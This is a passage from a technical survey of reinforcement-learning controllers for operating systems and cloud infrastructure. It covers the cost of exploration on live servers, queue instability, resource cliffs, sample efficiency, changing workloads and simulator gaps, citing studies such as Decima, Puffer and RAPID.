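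Much depends on whether anyone can measure U. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an earlier study of language models that write systems policies, concludes that such a search is only as good as its evaluator, and recommends developing a policy quickly in a simulator and then validating it precisely. Precise validation was straightforward for Sibyl because the researchers owned the devices and could time every request. A cloud provider can do the same on a test server by running programs whose response times it can record and comparing those times with the instructions per second that its controller maximises. Once the controller manages a customer's virtual machine, the provider can measure only the proxy, which may no longer reflect U under a new workload that the tests did not cover.

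## Exploration on a live machine

A controller with a perfect reward still has to try actions to learn their effects. On a running server, a bad action can keep slowing requests after the controller returns to a good one, because unfinished work has piled up in queues.

### Why a bad trial outlasts the decision

Suppose λ requests arrive each second at servers that can handle μ requests a second. The queue is stable if λ is less than μ. It still grows when requests arrive in bursts, but it keeps returning to a short length. If λ is greater than μ, the queue grows by λ − μ requests every second.

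Suppose 900 requests a second arrive at servers that can handle 1,000, and the controller tests whether hedging would help. Hedging means sending a duplicate of a slow request to a second server and using whichever answer comes first. The controller duplicates 20% of requests, and the servers finish both copies, so the load rises to 900 × 1.2 = 1,080 requests a second, 80 more than the servers can handle. After 10 seconds, 800 requests are waiting, and a new request waits about 0.8 seconds before a server starts on it. When the controller stops duplicating, the servers have spare capacity for only 100 requests a second, so they need another 8 seconds to clear the backlog. The 10-second trial causes delays for 18 seconds, during which 16,200 requests arrive.

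The recovery time is the backlog divided by μ − λ, so the same trial does much more harm on a busier system. At 950 requests a second, it leaves a backlog of 1,400, which takes 28 seconds to clear. At 990, it leaves 1,880, which takes over three minutes.

The delay also makes the trial hard to learn from. If the controller decides once a second and is rewarded for low latency, requests wait at most 0.08 seconds in the first second of duplication, so duplication looks almost harmless. In the first second after the controller stops duplicating, requests wait 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, so stopping looks terrible even though it was the right decision. A learner that credits each reward to the latest action would rate duplication higher. Including the queue length in the state helps, because the controller can then compare the two actions at the same backlog. Even so, *Queueing Network Controls via Deep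 Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the long-term effects of actions become less predictable as load rises, which is a difficulty for any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Short trials can also make a stable system unstable if there are enough of them. If the controller duplicates 20% of requests during a randomly chosen tenth of all seconds, the average load rises by 2%. A load of 900 requests a second becomes 918, which the servers can handle. A load of 990, which would be stable without exploration, becomes 1,009.8, and the backlog grows indefinitely.

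### How a growing queue defeats the learner

A controller that has only handled queues of up to 20 requests has no data on a queue of 800. If it keeps its estimates in a table, the entries for such a state still hold their starting values. If it uses a neural network, it has to extrapolate far beyond its training data, which neural networks do badly. The controller is therefore likely to choose a poor action, which makes the queue longer and takes the next state even further from the data.

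Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, call this the extrapolation loop. Training in a simulator reduces the problem because the program occasionally resets the state, but resetting a live machine would mean discarding users' requests. Real queues have a maximum length, but it is often so large that theorists treat it as infinite. A real server's queue stops growing when memory runs out or requests time out, so users get errors rather than waiting forever.

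*Stable Reinforcement Learning with Unbounded State Space* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2020) gives a small example of how easily an untrained controller starts the loop. At each time step, a server picks one of two queues to serve. A job arrives at queue *i* with probability λᵢ, and if the server picks that queue, it finishes a job with probability μᵢ. Keeping up with queue *i* therefore takes a share ρᵢ = λᵢ/μᵢ of the server's time. If ρ₁ + ρ₂ is below 1, the simple heuristic of always serving the longer queue keeps both stable.

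Suppose λ₁ = 0.36 and μ₁ = 0.6, while λ₂ = 0.15 and μ₂ = 0.5. The queues need 60% and 30% of the server's time, so it has enough capacity for both. An untrained controller that picks queues at random gives the first queue half of the time steps, so the server finishes 0.3 jobs from that queue per step on average. Since 0.36 arrive, the queue grows by about 6 jobs every 100 steps. The controller gives too much time to the second queue, which is often empty.

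Wigmore and colleagues tested two variants of proximal policy optimisation on four simulated communication networks. Each learned during one long run without resets, and one had a reward designed to teach stability first and good performance afterwards. In three of the networks, the backlog grew without bound under both learners. In the fourth, a wireless network with only two users, one learner kept the queues stable in all five runs and the other in three of five. This was the only network that a random policy could keep stable. Because an untrained controller acts almost at random, Wigmore and colleagues regard a random policy's ability to keep a network stable as a good indicator of whether an unprotected learner can work there. An operator could test a random policy in a simulator before deployment.

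*QGym* (2024), a benchmark of controllers for simulated queueing networks, reports the same failure more broadly. In every setting, unmodified proximal policy optimisation failed to stabilise the network. The algorithm can work for queues, since *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* had already used a version built for them to come within 1% of the best possible performance on one small simulated network. The failure comes from starting a general-purpose learner with no knowledge of queues.

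### What the theory guarantees

Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the number of states is finite and the controller tries every action in every state often enough. *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee can fail when queues have no maximum length.

Their theorem covers any learner, such as basic Q-learning, that keeps a separate estimate for each state and action and, after each step, updates only the estimate for the pair it just used. The system has two queues and two actions. Under certain conditions on the arrival rates, service rates and initial estimates, the learner has a positive probability of never returning to short queues, even though always taking the first action would keep the system stable. What it learned at queue lengths of 40 and 3 does not carry over to 41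 and 3, so in each new state it chooses as if it had no experience. If the mix of actions it takes in new states makes the queues grow, it keeps reaching new states and may never revisit the old ones often enough to learn.

Ayesta and colleagues also give an example in which two policies are each stable on their own, but a controller that switches between them while exploring is unstable. A learner can therefore be unsafe even if every action it may try would be safe if it were permanent.

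The theorem applies to fewer systems than the abstract suggests. In both worked examples, the system slows down so much when both queues contain jobs that jobs arrive faster than it can finish them. It recovers only because it works faster when one queue is empty. Programs that compete for a shared cache might behave like this, but two independent servers would not. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, which do generalize from one state to another, though simulations by Wigmore and colleagues suggest that they don't generalize well enough.

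Other theorems give conditions under which learning is safe. Shah and colleagues call a policy stable if, in the long run, the state stays within some bounded region with high probability and the expected time to return there is finite. They prove that one algorithm is stable in this sense. At each step, the algorithm simulates every action several times from the current state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on to a fixed depth. It averages the results to estimate the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Because it makes new estimates in every state it reaches, it can handle queue lengths it has not seen before.

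The proof assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and a clear gap between the best action and the next best. It also requires a Lyapunov function for the best policy, which measures how congested the system is and, whenever it is large, falls by at least some amount α per step on average. Such a function exists whenever the best policy is stable, and the algorithm does not need it as an input.

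The guarantee requires a lot of computation, however. Even in the more efficient version, which also assumes that the value of a state changes smoothly, the number of simulated steps grows faster than (1/α)^(2d+4), where *d* is the number of queues. With two queues, the exponent is 8, so halving α multiplies the work by more than 256. A heavily loaded system, where a guarantee would be most valuable, has a small α. The algorithm also needs an accurate simulator at every decision. Shah and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and it would be far too slow for a kernel that has microseconds to decide.

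Wigmore and colleagues make a cheaper guarantee by assuming more. Their controller has access to a fallback policy that is already known to keep the queues stable. While the total backlog is below a threshold, the neural network chooses the actions. Above the threshold, the fallback takes over. The proof has two parts:

- Above the threshold, the fallback reduces congestion on average, whatever the network has learned.
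- Below the threshold, the network can do only limited damage in one step, because only a limited number of packets can arrive.

Together these imply that the long-run average backlog is finite, though it may still be large. The theorem holds for any neural network, including an untrained one, but it requires the fallback to remain stable if the traffic changes. In the simulations, the combined controller took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 steps to achieve shorter queues than its classical fallback policies, which would be about 28 hours to three and a half days at one decision a second. Raising the threshold during training gives the network more freedom, but raising it too quickly can restart the extrapolation loop. A load balancer with "training wheels" uses a similar fallback.

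Another assumption is that the controller never leaves a server idle while work is waiting. In *QGym*, this restriction alone completely stabilised training, and the learner then beat traditional policies in most settings. However, the restriction would forbid the strategy DeepRM learned, which was to hold back long jobs to keep room for short ones, so the safer controller may perform somewhat worse.

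Spare capacity also helps, and controllers that learn to perform well on average still need it. *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (2026) studies systems in which every queue has its own "no-regret" learner, which over time does about as well on average as the best single choice would have done. The paper proves that these systems need extra capacity by a factor of 1/(1 − λ_max), where λ_max is the arrival rate at the busiest queue, and that this much is enough. If a packet arrives at the busiest queue in 20% of time steps, the factor is 1.25.

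### Resource cliffs

In the queueing models, the controller has a list of available actions but no information about how well they work. On a real server, two neighbouring settings can have very different effects. *QoS-Aware Resource Scheduling for Microservices*, which introduces a scheduler called OSML, measured this on a server with 36 logical cores and a processor cache divided into 20 equal parts, called ways. The server ran Linux 4.19, from 2018, so the exact figures are old. The researchers ran common cloud services and varied how many cores and cache ways each one received.

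| Service | Change | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses (translation) | 10 to 9 cache ways, with 6 cores | 34 ms | 4,644 ms |
| Moses (translation) | 6 to 5 cores, with 13 cache ways | 13 ms | 5,662 ms |
| Img-dnn (image recognition) | 9 to 8 cores | 56 ms | 15,000 ms |

The researchers call such a jump a resource cliff. Every service they tested had one, though for some, such as the MongoDB database, response time rose only severalfold.

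The likely explanation is queue stability. Nine cores may be just enough to keep up with the image-recognition requests, while eight fall slightly behind, so the backlog grows throughout the test. This would fit with the cliff moving from 3 cores to 11 as the load on that service rose from 2,000 to 6,000 requests a second. A controller that learned during a quiet hour that 5 cores were plenty would therefore be wrong during a busy one.

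Cliffs are dangerous for any method that changes one resource at a time and watches what happens. In the OSML experiments, a scheduler of this kind, which used a hand-written search and no reinforcement learning, managed three services sharing a server. Response times reached about 500 to 800 times those of a service running alone, and the scheduler took roughly 100 seconds to find a good allocation. It had little warning from response times, because removing one cache way could raise the response time of Moses from 34 milliseconds to over 4 seconds.

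OSML uses neural networks trained on recorded examples to predict where the cliff lies and recommend an allocation some distance from it. For instance, if a service needs at least 3 cores and 6 megabytes of cache, the recommendation might be 5 cores and 8 megabytes. A deep Q-network then corrects the allocation while the system runs. It can add or remove up to three cores and up to three cache ways, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 actions, including no change. In 5% of its decisions, it may pick an action at random. If all 49 actions were equally likely, a random pick would have a 33 in 49 chance of removing at least one core or cache way.

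If OSML cuts a service's resources and the service then misses its performance target, OSML reverses the cut. This limits how long the trial lasts, but OSML checks performance only once a second by default, and returning a core does not remove the requests that queued up in the meantime.

The reward for the Q-network also understates the severity of a performance cliff. When latency rises, the reward falls by the logarithm of the increase. If latency is in milliseconds, a rise from 34 to 4,644 lowers the reward only about 3.7 times as much as a rise from 34 to 44, although the increase is 461 times larger. The logarithm keeps a single bad measurement from overwhelming the estimates, but it also means the controller learns less from a disaster than it should.

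### How much harm each method of exploring can do

SmartOverclock makes one decision a second and chooses at random 10% of the time, which adds up to about 8,640 random decisions a day. This method is popular because it is simple, but it doesn't use anything the controller has learned, so the controller is as likely to explore an action that has already failed a thousand times as one that is nearly the best.

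An entropy bonus makes the probability of choosing each action depend on its estimated return. The designer adds β times the policy's entropy to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. In a single decision, the policy that maximises this sum gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated return. The policy chooses almost at random when β is large and almost always picks the action with the highest Q when β is small.

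Suppose a controller has three actions with estimated returns of 10, 9 and 0, and the third one sends a service over a cliff. If the estimates are correct and the state does not change, the controller would take each action this many times in a day of 86,400 decisions:

| Estimated return | 10% random choice | Entropy bonus, β = 2 | Entropy bonus, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80,640 | 53,556 | 76,101 |
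| 9 | 2,880 | 32,483 | 10,299 |
| 0 | 2,880 | 361 | almost never |

The entropy bonus mostly leads the controller to try the action that is nearly as good, which loses little reward. But a controller that has not yet learned about the cliff may estimate the third action's value at 9.5 and choose it thousands of times before the estimate falls. The right β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so if β stays fixed, a workload change that shrinks the differences in reward between actions makes the controller more random.

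Optimistic exploration adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the controller has seldom tried, then picks the action with the highest total. *Real-Time Scheduling via Reinforcement Learning* (Glaubius, Tidwell and colleagues, 2012) tests a version for scheduling in which the bonus is √(log(n k² c)/k), where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of times the task has run and *c* is a constant. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the bonus is 0.83 after one run, 0.31 after 100 and 0.04 after 10,000. An optimistic controller may therefore abandon a disastrous action after a few trials, whereas a controller that explores at random would repeat it every day.

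Exploration bonuses are risky because they steer the controller toward actions it has rarely or never tried in its current state. If it has 49 actions and keeps separate estimates for 100 states, it might make 4,900 first trials, including every one with disastrous results. A growing queue is worse, because each new length is a new state in which all the bonuses are large again.

Exploration can also decline on a schedule. If the chance of a random choice at decision *k* is 1/*k*, a controller makes only about 12 random decisions in its first day, compared with 8,640 at a constant 10%. After that it hardly explores, so it may not detect a change in workload. A constant rate lets the controller keep adapting, but its random choices also keep doing harm. Under any of these methods, the controller can choose an action that makes a queue unstable, because none of them accounts for how long the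 system would need to recover.

### When neglect forces a trial

There is evidence that some controllers need no deliberate exploration. Glaubius and colleagues simulated a scheduler that shares one resource between two tasks, such as two programs that both need a robot's arm. The designer sets a target share of time for each task, and the penalty at each moment is the distance between the actual and target shares. The scheduler can't interrupt a job, and it learns how long jobs last only by running them.

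The researchers generated 400 random problems and ran each method for 20,000 decisions per problem. They counted a mistake whenever the scheduler chose an action that was measurably worse than the best one. A scheduler that always took the action with the best current estimate made fewer mistakes than versions that explored at random, optimistically or by first running every task a fixed number of times. All the methods had fairly low error rates, so the advantage was small in absolute terms.

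Glaubius and colleagues suggest that the problem itself forces the scheduler to explore. If the scheduler neglects a task, that task falls further behind its target share, and the penalty keeps rising. Eventually the estimated benefit of running the task is so large that even a scheduler not designed to explore will run it, and so learn how long its jobs take.

Three features of the experiment made this work. The scheduler knew the cost formula, so it could calculate that neglect led to a high cost before it had tried the alternative. Job durations followed the same pattern in every state, so the scheduler could learn something about all states from one run of a task. In the theorem by Ayesta and colleagues, by contrast, experience in one state gives no information about the next. The simulation also restarted whenever the cost passed 50, which prevented the runaway growth that caused the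 learners on communication networks to fail.

The shared durations also make a mathematical guarantee possible, although the number of states is infinite. If the scheduler tries each of *n* tasks equally often, its value estimates are within ε of the correct ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ (32 W³ n / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴)) log(2Wn/δ)

observations, where W is the longest possible duration and γ the discount. The number of states does not appear. For two tasks with W = 32, γ = 0.95, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, however, the formula gives about 2.6 trillion observations, while the simulated schedulers did well within 20,000. Glaubius and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be tight.

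The argument applies when neglecting an action causes a growing problem that the controller can observe and that taking the action relieves. A scheduler with one queue per program may meet these conditions, provided its reward keeps falling as a neglected queue grows. A reward based on mean completion time might not, because the mean can improve while a single long job starves.

If SmartOverclock, a frequency controller, stopped exploring and stayed at a frequency that had become too low for the workload, its reward would not keep falling, and the counters would not show what a higher frequency might achieve. A one-second trial of a higher frequency wastes some electricity but leaves no backlog, so exploration does little harm here. It is much more dangerous for a controller that allocates cores near the point where performance drops sharply. That controller may also miss a better setting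 if it stops exploring, but a single wrong trial can delay thousands of requests.

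## Why learning takes so much experience and breaks when workloads change

A controller needs many trials to tell a good action from a slightly worse one, and even harmless trials take time. If the workload changes before the controller has finished learning, some of what it learned is already out of date. Reinforcement learning usually has low sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a lot of experience to reach a good policy. It needs even more on a computer because latency is noisy, and a quiet minute or a flood of requests may follow an action regardless of how good the action was.

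### How long one comparison takes

Suppose a controller compares two settings with mean latencies of 100 and 98 milliseconds. Single measurements vary widely, and in simple queueing models their standard deviation is as large as the mean. The controller wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. For each setting, it then needs this many independent measurements:

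n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, δ is the difference in means, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% and 80%. With σ = 100 and δ = 2, *n* is about 39,000. At one measurement every 500 milliseconds, that takes almost five and a half hours for each setting, or 38 hours for a controller with seven settings.

The number of measurements needed is inversely proportional to the square of δ, so large differences take far fewer to detect. A 20% difference takes about 390 measurements per setting, or just over three minutes. But measurements half a second apart are not independent. A queue that is long now will probably still be long at the next reading, so the controller learns less from each reading than the formula assumes. The best setting may also depend on the queue's length, in which case the controller has to make the comparison more than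 once.

A learner does not run significance tests, and one that wrongly chooses the 100-millisecond setting loses only 2%. But a policy's advantage often consists of many small gains, each from a single decision, and the learner has to detect those gains to find the better policy. A scheduler that is 20% better overall may gain very little from any one choice.

### Data used once and effects that arrive late

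On-policy methods also waste data, because they discard their records after each update. Each update changes the policy slightly, so the old records contain too many of the actions that the old policy favoured. An off-policy method can keep its records in a store called a replay buffer and repeatedly sample from it for training, but the records may describe a workload that no longer exists.

Delay adds noise, because the return that a controller uses to judge an action includes the random variation in every reward that follows. If the variation at each step is independent and has variance σ², the variance of the return is

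Var(G) = σ² / (1 − γ²)

This is about 5σ² at a discount of γ = 0.9 and about 50σ² at γ = 0.99. A controller that gives more weight to future rewards can discover actions whose benefits come later, but it may need ten times as many trials to measure an effect of the same size.

### When a good action looks bad

Much of this variation comes from the workload. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) studies systems in which an outside process, such as job arrivals, affects what happens next. A controller can receive a terrible return for a good decision if a burst of large jobs follows, while a quiet spell can produce an excellent return after a bad one.

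The usual baseline *b* in a policy-gradient update, the average return from the current state, does little to remove this noise because it mixes busy and quiet futures. The researchers proposed a baseline that also depends on the arrivals:

b(s, z) = E[ G | s, z ], where z = (zₜ, zₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₂, …)

Here *z* is the sequence of arrivals from step *t* onwards, and the average is over the actions the policy might take. Future arrivals aren't available to the controller when it acts, but the training program can read them from its records afterwards.

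In an invented example, a policy picks a good or a bad action with equal probability, and light and heavy arrivals are equally likely to follow. The average return is −11 when arrivals are light and −102 when they are heavy, which gives −56.5 overall.

| Action | Arrivals | Return | Return minus usual baseline | Return minus input-dependent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Light | −10 | +46.5 | +1 |
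| Good | Heavy | −100 | −43.5 | +2 |
| Bad | Light | −12 | +44.5 | −1 |
| Bad | Heavy | −104 | −47.5 | −2 |

With either baseline, the good action averages +1.5 and the bad one −1.5, so both eventually move the policy in the right direction. But every trial favours the good action with the input-dependent baseline, while a single trial with the usual baseline mostly reflects whether arrivals were light or heavy.

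Mao and colleagues prove that their baseline does not bias the average update. For a given state s and arrival sequence z, the baseline contributes b(s, z) Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s), summed over the actions. The sum equals Σ ∇π(a | s), which is zero because the action probabilities always add to 1. The proof requires that the controller's actions do not influence the arrivals. This is reasonable for a recorded trace, but on a live service, users who get slow responses may retry or leave.

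The researchers tested the idea on a simulated load balancer with two identical servers, where the best policy is to send each job to the shorter queue. A standard actor-critic learner struggled to find even this simple rule. The new baseline reduced the variance of the learner's updates by a factor of 50 and raised its test reward by 33%, to nearly the best possible. In two harder simulations, one of load balancing and one of video streaming, the standard learner did worse than the traditional heuristic, while the learner with the new baseline did better.

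To estimate the baseline efficiently, the training program runs the same arrivals several times with different actions. This is easy in a simulator and possible on a test server that replays a trace, but a production server receives each sequence of requests only once. Mao and colleagues left arrivals that can't be repeated to future work.

### What it cost to train Decima

Decima, the scheduler in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018), used this baseline and still needed a very large amount of experience. It is a policy-gradient controller for Spark, which splits large data-processing jobs into stages and runs them on a cluster. Decima chooses which stage to run next and how many worker processes that stage's job may use. Its neural network has only 12,736 parameters.

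The researchers trained Decima in a simulator for at least 50,000 iterations, with 16 parallel workers that simulated the same sequence of jobs. They report 1.5 seconds per iteration in one place and about 5 seconds in another, so training took roughly 21 hours to three days. If each worker ran one episode per iteration, Decima trained on 800,000 episodes. If an average episode contained only 20 job arrivals, 45 seconds apart, a real cluster would have needed almost 23 years to provide the same experience.

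The length of training episodes also affected what Decima learned. An untrained Decima let jobs pile up, so the researchers ended the early episodes quickly and lengthened them as the policy improved. When episodes ended at a predictable time, Decima learned to put off large jobs until after the end, where delays no longer counted against it. On a system where jobs never stop arriving, the same policy left some jobs waiting forever. The researchers fixed this by drawing each episode's length at random so Decima could not predict the end.

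On a testbed of 25 virtual machines, Decima's average completion time for a batch of jobs was 21% lower than that of the best heuristic, which the researchers had tuned separately for each experiment. But the advantage depended on the training workload. In another experiment, where jobs arrived every 45 seconds on average, the researchers compared versions of Decima trained on different arrival rates.

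| Scheduler | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Best heuristic | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained on arrivals every 45 s | 65.4 s |
| Decima, trained on arrivals every 75 s | 104.8 s |
| Decima, trained on a mixture of rates | 82.3 s |
| Decima, trained on a mixture and given the current rate | 76.6 s |

The version trained on a quieter cluster was 15% slower than the heuristic. Training on a mixture helped, but removed much of the advantage on this particular workload. All these averages have a spread of roughly 24 to 38 seconds, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The researchers suggested that Decima might adjust its policy while running, but they saw the amount of experience this would take as a major obstacle when the workload changes quickly.

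### A controller that has to keep learning

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) investigated that obstacle in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*. Their main experiment simulated a proxy that forwards each request to whichever of ten servers has the shortest queue. One request in ten takes ten times as long as it should. The controller decides how long the proxy waits before hedging a slow request, choosing from six timeouts between 3 and 300 milliseconds or turning hedging off.

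It makes one choice every 500 milliseconds, based on queue lengths, recent arrival rates and processing times, and the load on the servers. Its reward is the negative of the 95th-percentile latency during that half-second. The servers were simulated, but the arrivals came from traces a large web company recorded on a production cluster on one day in February 2018.

On a workload that didn't change, the main learner, an actor-critic method, took 6,000 updates to converge, with 128 decisions per update. That is over 700,000 decisions, or more than four days of continuous operation. Hamadanian and colleagues call this the convergence time and describe each schedule of changing workloads by a ratio:

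ratio = time a workload lasts / convergence time

At a ratio of 1, a workload lasts just long enough for the controller to learn it. At 0.001, the workload changes about every six minutes.

Exploration caused the first difficulty. The controller gradually stopped exploring because constant exploration had led to poor policies. When a new workload then arrived, the controller could only fine-tune its existing policy and did not find a good one. It therefore had to recognise each new workload and start exploring again.

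### Forgetting

Exploring again led to another problem, catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for every workload, so training on workload B also changes the weights that made it good at workload A, and no data from A arrives to correct them. When A returns, the controller has to learn it again.

At a ratio of 1, a single network forgot earlier workloads even when it received the arrival rate and job sizes as inputs. Those inputs hardly varied within any one workload, so the network did not learn to behave differently when they changed. At a ratio of 0.001, the same network did well because it encountered every workload many times while it was still learning.

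Rapid change can be less harmful than slow change if the same conditions keep coming back and the controller can tell them apart. Long-lasting changes, such as a new version of a popular program that stays in use for weeks, are more likely to erase what the controller learned earlier.

To solve this, the researchers trained a separate policy for each workload and switched between them. A detector identified the active workload, and only the matching policy ran and learned. At both ratios, separate policies that also received the workload inputs performed nearly as well as an ideal controller that always had the right policy ready. They still worked when the detector was wrong 10% of the time.

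### Replay buffers

A replay buffer seems to be a simpler remedy, since a network that keeps training on old records should not forget what it learned from them. Hamadanian and colleagues tested this with a variant of the deep Q-network and four ways of choosing which records to keep. In their tests, one schedule cycled through three workloads, another introduced a new workload late, and a third removed a workload for a long time before bringing it back.

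| Buffer | Contents | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Recent records | Forgot earlier workloads |
| Large | Nearly all records | Learned a late workload poorly |
| Paired | A large and a small buffer, sampled equally | Forgot a workload that had been absent for long |
| One per workload | Separate records, sampled equally | Did worse than the paired buffers on a late workload |

The large buffer failed because it diluted new experience. For example, at two decisions a second, 20 days of familiar workloads produce about 3.5 million records. A full day of a new workload adds only 173,000, so more than 95% of the training still uses records from familiar workloads. The small buffer avoids this problem but discards all the old records.

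No buffer worked well under all three schedules, and an operator can't know in advance which schedule a server will follow. The buffer with separate records for each workload also needs a detector, so it still has the problem of recognising when the workload changes.

### Busy periods that drown out idle ones

A single network also tends to fit quiet workloads poorly. Suppose latency is about 10 milliseconds on an idle system and 500 on a busy one, and the network's estimates are 10% off for both, giving errors of 1 and 50 milliseconds. Training usually minimises the squared error, which is 1 for the idle system and 2,500 for the busy one, so it adjusts the network almost entirely to reduce errors in busy periods.

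On a production trace that switched often between low and high load, the single actor-critic network performed well under high load but worse than separate policies when the system was idle. The deep Q-network likewise gave up performance on low-latency workloads until the researchers scaled the rewards to similar sizes. Scaling requires the designer to know each workload's typical latency, which again means telling the workloads apart.

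### Detecting that the workload has changed

Several general-purpose methods are meant to detect workload changes without any knowledge of the system. Hamadanian and colleagues tried one that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treats the workload as new when its predictions keep failing. With its default settings, it created hundreds of models on the production traces. Even after tuning, it did not separate the workloads correctly. One trace changed so smoothly that no clear break appeared. In another, workloads changed before reaching the minimum duration the method assumes, and the method started new models at random.

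The researchers' own detector grouped moments by arrival rate and job size, which they knew to be important. On the smoothly changing trace, the complete system with separate policies had tail latency that was 22% lower on average than a single actor-critic network's, and at best half as high.

That comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers fitted the detector to the same trace they used in the test, but on a live server it would have to recognise workloads nobody had recorded. They also stretched the 24-hour trace so that the load changed more slowly relative to the convergence time. The experiment is good evidence that generic detectors struggle with real arrivals, but weaker evidence of how well a hand-designed detector would handle months of unexpected changes.

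### Learning without safeguards

All these experiments used a safeguard that turned hedging off when any queue held more than 50 jobs and returned control to the learner once every queue held fewer than 3. According to the appendix, tail latency during exploration without the safeguard could be ten times higher than the worst latency with it. Some runs without the safeguard never learned, and their queues grew beyond tens of thousands of jobs.

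This happens because once every job waits more than 300 milliseconds, all six timeouts duplicate every job. Only turning hedging off lets the queues shrink, and a controller that chooses at random does this about one time in seven. Meanwhile, the queues keep growing, and the controller is caught in the extrapolation loop that Wigmore and colleagues later described.

A safeguard can also deprive the learner of useful experience. In a second simulation, of video streaming, a simple heuristic took over whenever the viewer's device had little video buffered. This prevented long interruptions early in training, but the controller no longer practised on the most difficult states. Hamadanian and colleagues solved this by telling the controller that the buffer was lower than it really was, so that it learned to handle a shortage while the viewer was in no danger of one. This works because the amount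 of buffered video follows a simple formula, but an overloaded memory system or processor cache is harder to fake.

In the streaming simulation, the researchers switched between five artificial groups of users with different network connections. A single learner did worse than the heuristic, while separate policies beat the heuristic and did about as well as the ideal controller.

The next year, *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2023) proposed a method that avoids forgetting with a single network and without workload labels. When it updates the policy on current data, it limits how much the policy's outputs can change on older data from different conditions. In simulations of robots and computer systems, the method matched an ideal agent trained in advance on all the conditions. Such a method preserves what the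 controller has already learned, but the controller still has to gather experience of each new workload.

### Why simulators do not remove the problem

A simulator can provide years of experience in a day and makes exploration harmless. But how well the policy works after deployment then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real machine and whether the training workload resembles the real one.

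Hamadanian and colleagues tested the effect of the workload alone by training and testing the hedging controller on identical simulated servers but different day-long traces. Tail latency was worse than with matching traces, even between two services whose traces looked similar.

Building the simulator also takes a lot of work. Decima's designers had to model the two to three seconds that Spark needs to start a new worker process, the slower first tasks of each stage, and the extra cost of running many tasks in parallel. Their simulator then predicted the running time of jobs on a shared cluster with an average error of at most 9%. When they left out the delay for moving a worker between jobs, it underestimated running times, and a policy trained there would have moved workers too often.

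The best comparison of simulated and live results comes from video streaming. For *Learning in situ* (2019), Yan, Ayers and colleagues ran Puffer, a public website that streams television. A streaming service stores each few seconds of video in several versions, and an algorithm picks which one to send next. If that version is too large for the viewer's connection, the video stalls. For about seven months, Puffer randomly assigned each viewer to one of five algorithms without telling them which. The main analysis covers 8.5 years of viewing time.

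| Algorithm | Training | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based heuristic | None | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| Fugu | Supervised learning on Puffer's own data | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |

Pensieve had beaten the heuristic in its designers' tests. On Puffer, its picture quality was lower than the heuristic's, and its stalls were statistically indistinguishable. The comparison of picture quality is a little unfair to Pensieve, which maximised the amount of data per second of video, and Yan and colleagues could not change it to maximise quality directly. When they ran the algorithms in an emulator, a program that imitates recorded network connections, Pensieve stalled the least, but that ranking did not carry over to the live website.

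Reinforcement learning was not the only cause. Fugu uses supervised learning to train a neural network that predicts how long each piece of video will take to arrive, and a conventional algorithm then picks the version. When the researchers trained this network in the emulator instead of on live data, Fugu performed far worse on the website than every other algorithm. Training on records of real use can fix this for a supervised learner. The fix is harder for reinforcement learning because the learner needs an environment that responds to its decisions, either a simulator or the live system.

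Live training on Puffer would have run into the statistical problem described at the start of this section. Only about 3% of streams stalled, so even with a year of viewing for each algorithm, the researchers could not have confirmed a 20% reduction in stalled time. They also describe a test on Facebook's production traffic, in which a controller similar to Pensieve raised the amount of data per second of video by 1.6%. Across 30 million streams, any change in stalls was indistinguishable from noise.

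Puffer also provides evidence that a learned model can keep working well without retraining. In August 2019, Yan and colleagues compared a version of Fugu trained in February with one retrained every day, and found no significant difference. That trial lasted only about three weeks and could have missed a small effect. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that over almost three years, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stalled time by about 4%.

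This result from Puffer is encouraging for designers who want to train a model only once, but it does not carry over to schedulers or memory managers. How often a controller needs retraining depends on what it has learned. Fugu's network predicts only transmission times, and a conventional algorithm makes the decisions. Decima's policy, by contrast, had learned to suit a particular arrival rate and did worse than a heuristic when the rate changed.

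### Learning in minutes

Faster and less noisy feedback can also shorten learning. *RAPID* (Penney, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a server that runs an important program, such as a web server, alongside less urgent batch jobs. Its controller divides memory bandwidth and processor frequency between them, with six settings for each resource and therefore 36 combinations. The goal is to run the batch jobs as fast as possible while the important program meets its service-level objective.

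Programs on public clouds often run for less than an hour or two, but earlier reinforcement-learning controllers took several hours to learn. Penney and colleagues trace the delay to noisy measurements. On their testbed, the 99th-percentile latency over one second could differ from its long-term average by more than 100%, even at a constant request rate. A controller that averages latency over many seconds gets a reliable reward but can make only a few decisions a minute.

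RAPID replaces most of the measurements with predictions, in four steps:

1. It tries about 20 combinations of settings for five seconds each, 100 seconds in total. For each one it records latency and several hardware counters, such as the number of cache misses.
2. It trains a small statistical model to predict latency from the counters, which are much less noisy.
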